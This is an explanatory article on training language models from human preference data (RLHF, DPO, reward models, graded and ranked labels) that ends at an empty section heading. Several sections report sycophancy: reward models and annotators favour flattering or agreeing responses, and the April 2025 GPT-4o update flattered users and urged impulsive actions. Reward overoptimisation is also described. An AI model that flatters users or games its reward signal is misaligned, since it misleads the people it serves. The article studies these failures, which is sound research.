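# Expert annotation and preference data beyond A/B choices in training language models

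## How human preferences train a language model

Preference data are human judgements of a language model's responses, which developers use to train the model to produce more of what people judged good. In the simplest case, an A/B choice, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Doctors, lawyers, engineers, writers and other specialists can also explain how much better the chosen response is, where the worse one goes wrong and why, how it should read instead, and which criteria any good response should meet. Training on these more detailed judgements requires additional methods, most of which researchers have built on top of the methods for A/B choices.

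### Imitating good answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes a response by drawing tokens one after another. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for producing responses to prompts. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. A model that predicts web pages well may still answer questions poorly, because a question on a web page may be followed by more questions instead of an answer.

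In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions.

Writing example answers is slow, and for some tasks it is barely possible. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the core intuition behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from people's comparisons of its attempts. Few people could specify the motion joint by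 joint, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Comparisons also cover the model's own mistakes, which a collection of well-written answers does not contain.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the fine-tuned model. Developers sample several of its responses to each prompt and ask people to compare them. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses. Then they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

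For the first step Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses at a time to put in order. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. No annotator ever supplies that number. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that ties the scores of two responses to the chance that a person picks one over the other:

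$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a one-half probability of being chosen over B. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A lead of two points gives 88%, and three points 95%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

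Fitting the reward model means finding parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one passed over, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

averaged over all pairs in the data. Suppose the current scores put A one point above B. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and the correction is larger. Each choice moves the gap in favour of the chosen response, with a force equal to the probability that the formula had given to the opposite choice. A vote for A therefore widens the gap with force 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it with force 0.73. When 73 annotators in a hundred vote for A and 27 for B, the two pulls cancel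 and the gap stays at one point. The score difference is thus the logarithm of the odds that people choose A. It depends on how often they choose A, and how strongly any one of them felt about it never enters the formula.

Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into groups and trained reward models on the choices of all but one group. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors in the group left out. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a contractor's choices almost as well as another contractor would.

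### Training the policy against the scores

A reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen, which lets it stand in for people through a long training run. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards whatever scores well. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective has two terms:

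$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the penalty for that response is $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$ points of reward.

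The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. Annotators mostly compared responses from the starting model, so the scores for text unlike those responses are close to guesses. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly (reward overoptimisation), or to repeat one high-scoring answer with little variation.

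The results made RLHF the standard method. Annotators preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3. Most of these annotators had also supplied the training data, which might have biased them toward the new model, but contractors who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. The training lowered performance on some public benchmarks, and mixing in more next-token prediction recovered much of the loss. A different group of judges would have produced a different reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

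### Direct preference optimisation

A reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can spoil the policy, which is the motive that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives for a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a known fact about the RLHF objective, namely that its best solution has an exact form:

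$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B the same probability, and A scores one point higher. The best policy then produces A about 2.7 times as often as B at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$.

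Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. The way round this is to solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

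$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

RLHF turns choices into scores and then scores into probabilities. Developers can work back from the best policy's probabilities to the scores, because a response's score measures, up to a constant, how much more likely the policy makes that response than the reference model does. They can therefore fit the probabilities to the choices directly, with the policy also serving as the reward model.

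At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives every pair even odds. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show how the two methods compare at larger sizes.

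One drawback of DPO is that its basic form trains only on the responses in the data set, whereas a reward model can keep scoring new responses as the policy changes. Lambert stresses that preference data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Comparisons that specialists made for an earlier model may therefore be less useful for training a newer one, with either method.

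### Two meanings of A/B testing, and judges that are models

People use "A/B testing" for two different procedures. In the first, an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks one, producing a label that can be used in the losses above. The second is a live A/B test, a long-standing practice in the software industry. A company gives one version of a product to some of its users and another version to the rest, then compares the two groups' ratings and behaviour. A user typically sees only one version and may not know that the other exists. The test can show which version did better on average, but not, by itself, which of two responses to a given prompt was better.

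A/B testing and A/B choices are easy to confuse because consumer products now collect both kinds of data. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses side by side and asks for a preference. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert classifies this as A/B testing in production, though the user is making a plain A/B choice. Depending on the application, a company may train on such choices or only use them to compare models.

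A language model can also compare or score responses in place of a human annotator, and is then called an LLM judge. It receives the prompt, one or more responses and written instructions on what to look for, and it outputs a choice or a grade. Unlike a reward model, it does not have to be trained on human choices for this task, and developers can change its standard by rewriting the instructions. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues cited work in which models labelled preference data on safety, with a text rubric as the only human contribution. Many teams now use such labels to avoid the cost of human data. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows what mixture of human and machine judgements went into their latest models.

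### From taste tests to specialists

The mathematics is much older than language models. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to build a scale for qualities that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings, from how often judges call one specimen better than another. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) recounts that his interest came from tests of taste and smell, and that Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the same formula for chess in 1929. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other in 7 of 10, and the pooled figures showed no clear preference for any diet. Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, with people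 choosing between short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a broad range of written instructions in 2022.

The judges in those last two projects were not specialists. Christiano's contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched clips of one to two seconds, and answered in three to five seconds on average. The screening test for InstructGPT selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. Non-specialists can judge a backflip or a short story about a bear, but judging a differential diagnosis, a contract clause or a proof takes expertise, because the worse answer may be more fluent and its error may be invisible to anyone outside the field.

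Collecting more comparisons from the same judges averages out random errors, but not errors that most of the judges share. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. But if most annotators prefer the more confident of two diagnoses, the Bradley-Terry fit scores confident answers higher, and training then makes the model's answers more confident. Shared errors are the main reason to use expert annotators, people with training or work experience in a field who judge, correct or write model responses in that field. According to Lambert, demand for them is now so high that developers have to book mathematics or coding annotation weeks ahead.

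## What a plain A/B choice records and what it leaves out

### One bit per comparison

A plain A/B choice has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, whether or not the annotator is an expert. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice carries less when the outcome is easy to predict. If 73 out of 100 annotators would pick A, one annotator's pick carries about 0.84 bits on average, and if 95 would, it carries about 0.29.

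A plain A/B label does not record how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen item. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of two people who compare the same two items. One strongly prefers the first and the other slightly prefers the second. Graded answers would favour the first item, but plain choices produce a tie. To learn preference strength, researchers must ask for it or, as in *ResponseRank* (2025), infer it from other data collected with the choice.

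An A/B choice also doesn't record whether both responses are bad. Suppose two answers to a question about chest pain both omit the warning signs of a heart attack, and a cardiologist picks the clearer one. The label is the same as it would be for two excellent answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only score differences enter the reward model's loss, so the reward model cannot register the shared fault either. Training makes the clearer bad answer more likely, and the label contains no information about what a good answer would include.

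The label also doesn't show where the fault is. A rejected 400-word answer may contain only one wrong number, yet DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including its correct sentences.

The missing reason matters most for expert data. Suppose an adult asks how much paracetamol is safe to take in a day. Answer A warmly gives the usual maximum of 4 grams, and answer B curtly gives 8 grams, which is dangerous. A doctor picks A for its dose and a lay user who does not know the limit picks A for its warmth, but both choices produce the same record, A over B.

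To see what a reward model can learn from that record, let the reward be $r = w_d\,d + w_t\,t$, where $d$ is 1 if the dose is right and $t$ is 1 if the tone is warm. Then

$$r(A) - r(B) = w_d + w_t$$

If 73% of annotators pick A, the Bradley-Terry fit requires the two weights to add up to 1. Many pairs of weights do, and they disagree about a new comparison between a curt answer with the right dose and a warm answer with the wrong one:

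| Weight on dose | Weight on tone | Chance that A beats B | Chance that curt and right beats warm and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

A doctor's knowledge makes a difference only in pairs where tone does not already favour the correct answer, so more labels on pairs like the first would not help, even if doctors supplied them all. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use the term "measurable preferences" for the features on which a data set's paired responses differ. If both responses in every pair gave the right dose, doctors' choices between them could not teach the reward model to prefer correct doses.

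Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of a mushroom forager whose reward depends on colour, shape and weight. Picking one mushroom over another doesn't show which of these features mattered, but a forager who names colour and shape also implies that weight may not matter.

### What annotators and reward models favour

Real preference data contain many cues like the warm tone. Movva and colleagues searched seven widely used data sets for such cues without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the difference between two responses with a few active features out of 32. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

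On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, responses with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher, while refusals had one 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. Preferences also conflicted between data sets, with flippant jokes helping a response on LMArena and hurting it in HH-RLHF.

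A plain A/B choice doesn't record why the annotator preferred a response, and the missing reason can mislead. In the Community Alignment data set, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left. Reading the examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the same labels could learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including where a user needs to hear about it.

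These effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, where correctness may matter more than style. The results therefore don't show how much style influences a doctor comparing two diagnoses.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated individual cues by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, the exaggerated trait correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

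The reward models' training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn to apply a modest preference like this consistently. Using an LLM judge instead did not remove the problem. Three proprietary models used as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

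Length is harder to classify as a bias, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest effect of length on people's choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collected evidence that two methods of weakening the link between reward and length also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. The problem remains open. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) introduced a test built from pairs in which people rejected the longer response, even though it had at least as much formatting as the shorter one.

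Agreement with the user is the most worrying of these cues, since it can reward a model for confirming a mistake. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they sampled 64 responses that endorsed the answer and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Agreement became more common on those prompts, and less common on the others, as the researchers sampled more responses and kept only the highest-scoring one.

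Training can turn a mild preference among annotators into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its responses, and 73% of annotators prefer endorsement to correction, which makes endorsement score one point higher. Under the formula for the best policy, training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2.7 and raises the rate to 40%. The rate reaches 65% with $\beta = 0.5$ and exceeds 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. A real training run only approximates this optimum.

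Annotators may reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under the same conditions can share a bias, so high agreement between annotators is no safeguard. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for responses that agree with the user is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suspected the same, in a remark Lambert quotes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). Neither tests this, but chatbot users who rate responses are judging answers to their own prompts.

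### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The main source for what happened is OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trained GPT-4o by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict these ratings. Each rating applies to a single response, so users can mark every answer as bad, which an A/B choice does not allow. But like an A/B choice, a rating is one bit and does not record the user's reason. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

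Before the launch, the offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran a live A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Such tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The ratings were therefore both a training signal and part of the test, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on both.

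OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the new version at length, and some said its behaviour felt "slightly off". No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discourage it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good measurements, and it chose to launch.

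The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

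OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal probably added to the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so the signal's contribution is unknown.

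OpenAI then changed its launch process. Testers' impressions of problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a launch, even when live A/B tests look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run an early trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and describe known limitations with each update.

The testers' remarks contained a hint of a problem that did not show up in the company's ratings and measurements, but this does not establish that the experts were right and the users wrong. The testers had not named sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and "slightly off" gave the company little to act on. They were also experts in model behaviour, not therapists or doctors who might have recognised a specific harm. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that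 caused no trouble, so nobody can tell how reliable their unease was as a warning.

### The case for simple choices

Most large preference data sets still rely on plain choices, for good reasons. Christiano's contractors needed only a few seconds for each one. Annotators who pick the better response don't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, or share a standard with each other. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey posted in August 2026 without peer review, notes that people use rating scales inconsistently and tend to pick ratings near the middle.

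Strength labels can even make a ranking worse. Xu and colleagues proved this for a method that ranks items by adding up the outcomes of their comparisons. In their model, an outcome $k$ runs from $-K$ to $K$ without zero: its sign shows which item won and its size shows by how much. If $\gamma$ is the true difference between the items, the probability of each outcome is

$$P(k) \propto \exp\big(\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma) + \psi(k)\big)$$

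where $\phi$ is an increasing function and $\psi$ depends only on the size of $k$. Take a pair in which the better item wins 73% of the time, and let annotators report "slightly" (1) and "much" (2) equally often. The signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean of the outcomes divided by their variance, is 0.27 for plain choices and 0.24 for graded ones. Matching the plain choices would take about 14% more graded comparisons.

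This result depends on the strong assumption that the true difference $\gamma$ affects only which item wins. Under this assumption, once the winner is known, "much better" is as likely for two nearly equal items as for two very unequal ones, so the grades contain only noise. If a doctor says "much better" more often when the other answer is dangerous, the assumption fails and the proof no longer applies. The theorem is a fair warning about careless use of a scale, but it doesn't show whether experts use one carelessly.

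The August 2026 survey measured what different labels contribute on HelpSteer3, a data set in which several annotators judged each pair and gave a choice, a score and written feedback. The target was the majority choice for the pair, $Y^*$. The mutual information between this target and one annotator's choice $P$ is the number of bits by which knowing $P$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y^*$:

$$I(Y^*; P) = H(Y^*) - H(Y^* \mid P)$$

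Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The researchers estimated it from how well a simple classifier predicted the majority. They gave the classifier the choice alone, then added the score, then a numerical summary of the written reasons. The choice held most of the information, and the scores and written reasons added only a little.

Using the majority vote as the target favours this outcome, because each annotator's own choice counts towards the majority. If three annotators toss coins, each still matches the majority 75% of the time, so one vote provides 0.19 bits of information about a random result. If the three always agree, one vote provides the full bit, and a written reason can add nothing. The analysis also treats the majority as correct, so if two lay users outvote a doctor and pick a warm answer with the wrong dose, the doctor's explanation gets no credit for being right.

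Written feedback did better on other measures. It added about 0.89 bits of information on the size of the annotator's score beyond what the direction of the choice gave, and essentially none when the researchers shuffled the texts between annotators. The difference between the comments on two responses also pointed slightly in the same direction as the difference between the responses, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07, compared with zero for shuffled texts. This is weak evidence that comments can guide improvement, because a comment that only repeated words from its response would also show some similarity.

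*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* also claims that written feedback explains why annotators disagree, but its test predicted disagreement from the two responses without using the feedback. It concludes more broadly that the value of a label depends on the goal. Plain choices are enough to learn what annotators generally prefer, but locating an error in a chain of reasoning or specifying a style requirement takes richer feedback.

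## Comparisons with strength, rank and written reasons

Once an expert has read two long answers closely enough to choose between them, it takes little more effort to say how much better the chosen one is or to add a sentence of explanation. Developers can keep the Bradley-Terry model with small changes to the loss. Much of the evidence on whether these additions help comes from two data sets that NVIDIA released in 2024 and 2025.

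### How much better

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to rate each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" was for responses that were equally correct, followed the instructions equally well, and differed only in polish or taste. "Better" was mostly for pairs in which one response was clearly preferable but the other was still acceptable. "Much better" was for pairs such as a correct answer and an incorrect one. For example, a doctor comparing a response that gives the correct 4-gram daily limit for paracetamol with one that gives 8 grams would have to rate the first "much better".

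Rules like these weaken the case against strength labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 93% of the strong preferences were on pairs whose separate helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points on a five-point scale. This counts against Xu and colleagues' assumption that, once the winner is clear, the reported strength carries no information about the true difference. The same annotators gave both judgements, though, so part of the match may come from their wish to be consistent.

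Two losses make use of the strength. Let A be the chosen response and $m$ the strength, from 1 to 3. The margin loss, which Meta's Llama 2 team introduced in 2023, subtracts $m$ from the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) - m\big)$$

The strength-weighted loss, which Wang and colleagues proposed, multiplies the plain loss by $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\,m \log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

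If the current gap is 0.5, the plain loss is 0.47. A weight of 3 raises it to 1.42, and a margin of 1 raises it to 0.97. What matters for training is the force with which each pair widens the gap. For a pair that annotators marked "much better" ($m = 3$), the forces are:

| Current gap | Plain loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong way round) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
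| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With a margin, the correction for a pair never exceeds 1, so a badly misjudged pair gets hardly more than it would under the plain loss. Most of the extra correction goes to pairs that the reward model already orders correctly. Weighting instead puts most of the correction on pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

Weighting also changes what the scores mean. Suppose 73 annotators find A slightly better and 27 find B much better. The unweighted fit puts A one point ahead. If each "much better" vote counts three times as much as a "slightly better" vote, the totals are 73 for A and 81 for B, and B finishes about 0.1 points ahead. B should win if the 27 noticed a dangerous dose, but not if they just tend to choose strong ratings.

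Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The plain and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the weighted loss reached 92.7%. When they started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, the plain loss reached 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the weighted loss 93.7%. The gain of about one point from weighting is small, and it is less certain than the scores suggest because, for each setting, they saved several checkpoints and reported the one that scored best on RewardBench itself.

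The strengths made no clear difference in DPO. The researchers tested plain, margin and weighted versions on Arena Hard, in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses to 500 difficult user prompts with those of a fixed reference model. The versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

### Ties and pairs with no good answer

The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences rather than choose a neutral score. Some pairs still tied when annotators leaned slightly in opposite directions and their average rounded to zero. The researchers left these pairs, 22% of the total, out of training.

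Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, regard this as a waste of labels that somebody paid for. Meta's annotators for Llama 3, they report, chose among four levels of strength, but the training merged the top two levels and discarded the other two. They propose to give each label a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and to train on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinal}} = -\,z \log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) - (1 - z)\log \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big)$$

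Here "A is better" has $z = 1$, "slightly better" has 0.75, and a tie has 0.5. When $z = 1$, the second term is zero, leaving the plain loss. The force on the gap $r(A) - r(B)$ is $z - \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$. For every label except the extremes, this force is zero at some gap, which is 0 for a tie and 1.1 for "slightly better". If the current gap is 0.5, a "slightly better" label widens it with force 0.13 and a tie narrows it with force 0.12.

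Their theory assumes only that, for any pair, the labels average out to the share of people who prefer A. If that share is 80%, A/B labels equal 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If annotators may also declare a tie, scored as 0.5, 60% could answer "A" and 40% "tie". The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same thing from less noisy labels. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase, and may reduce, the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models fits pure noise.

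Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed that the grades are noise, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed that they are right on average. A developer can't tell from either theorem which assumption fits their annotators. Liu and colleagues propose bringing annotators closer to the second assumption with a guideline that defines "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response.

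That definition conflates how many people prefer an answer with how much better the answer is. Everyone may agree that an answer without a typo is slightly better, in which case the share is 100% even though the difference is tiny. The definition also works badly for expert annotators. If most lay users would pick a warmly worded answer that gives the wrong dose, a pharmacist who follows the guideline exactly has to mark that answer as better. For expert data, the population would have to be other experts.

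In the paper's experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate on prompts like the training data and on different ones. Replacing a certain proportion of clear preferences with ties also helped. One of the four label systems supplied the exact share of people who prefer A, which no human annotator could provide. This experiment is therefore better evidence for the theory than for how people use a scale.

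A tie between two bad answers needs different treatment, so HelpSteer2-Preference included a seventh option, "neither response is valid". In an example from its guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other says 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. None of the losses above can use these votes, and the researchers excluded them.

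### Ranking several responses

Instead of judging pairs, an expert can put several responses in order. The usual model for the result is the Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the order $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$ is

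$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With three responses that score 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring one ranks first with probability 0.67, and the second then ranks above the third with probability 0.73. The order that matches the scores therefore has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72.

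The alternative is to split the ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these carry at most about half the information that 36 separate choices could, because nine responses can be ordered in only 362,880 ways (18.5 bits). When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO that trains on whole rankings.

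Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds of picking one response over another do not depend on what else is in the list. Responses sampled from one model can break this assumption because some are near-copies of each other. Suppose an engineer has no preference between two designs, and the list contains one response with the first design and two almost identical responses with the second. The engineer will rank the first design top about half the time, but Plackett-Luce, with equal scores for all three responses, predicts a third of the time. A ranking also doesn't record how strong each preference is, so the gap between third and fourth place may be trivial or enormous.

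### Separate judgements of named qualities

An expert can also choose the better response separately for each of several named qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. Each quality then has its own Bradley-Terry loss and score $r_k$, and developers combine the scores as $r = \sum_k w_k r_k$. Developers therefore use the weights $w_k$ to set the balance between dose and tone themselves, which the doctor's single choice in the paracetamol example left unspecified.

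HelpSteer2 used ratings instead of choices. Before comparing two responses, annotators rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression reward model learns to predict these ratings by minimising the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_k \big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

where $s_k$ is the annotators' rating of the response on quality $k$. Each response has its own target, so two bad answers can both receive low scores. The scores also keep the meaning of the scale, from 0 for "not helpful" to 4 for "perfectly helpful". Bradley-Terry scores have no such anchor: on RewardBench, those of the best model in the study ran from −33.5 to 2.65. A developer who wants to keep only good responses as training examples can therefore set a threshold on regression scores, but not on Bradley-Terry ones.

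Wang and colleagues had annotators give both ratings and comparisons for the same responses, so they could compare the two methods fairly. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch (92.7%). Using all five qualities lowered the score to 92.4%, even though the researchers had searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench. At least on this benchmark, the separate ratings added nothing useful to the overall judgement of helpfulness.

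Comparisons picked up differences that the ratings missed. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response. Training first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons with the strength-weighted loss gave the best results: 93.7%, and 94.1% after the researchers extrapolated the change in the model's parameters a little further. When they instead derived the comparisons from the ratings, the second stage added nothing (92.9%).

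### Written reasons for a choice

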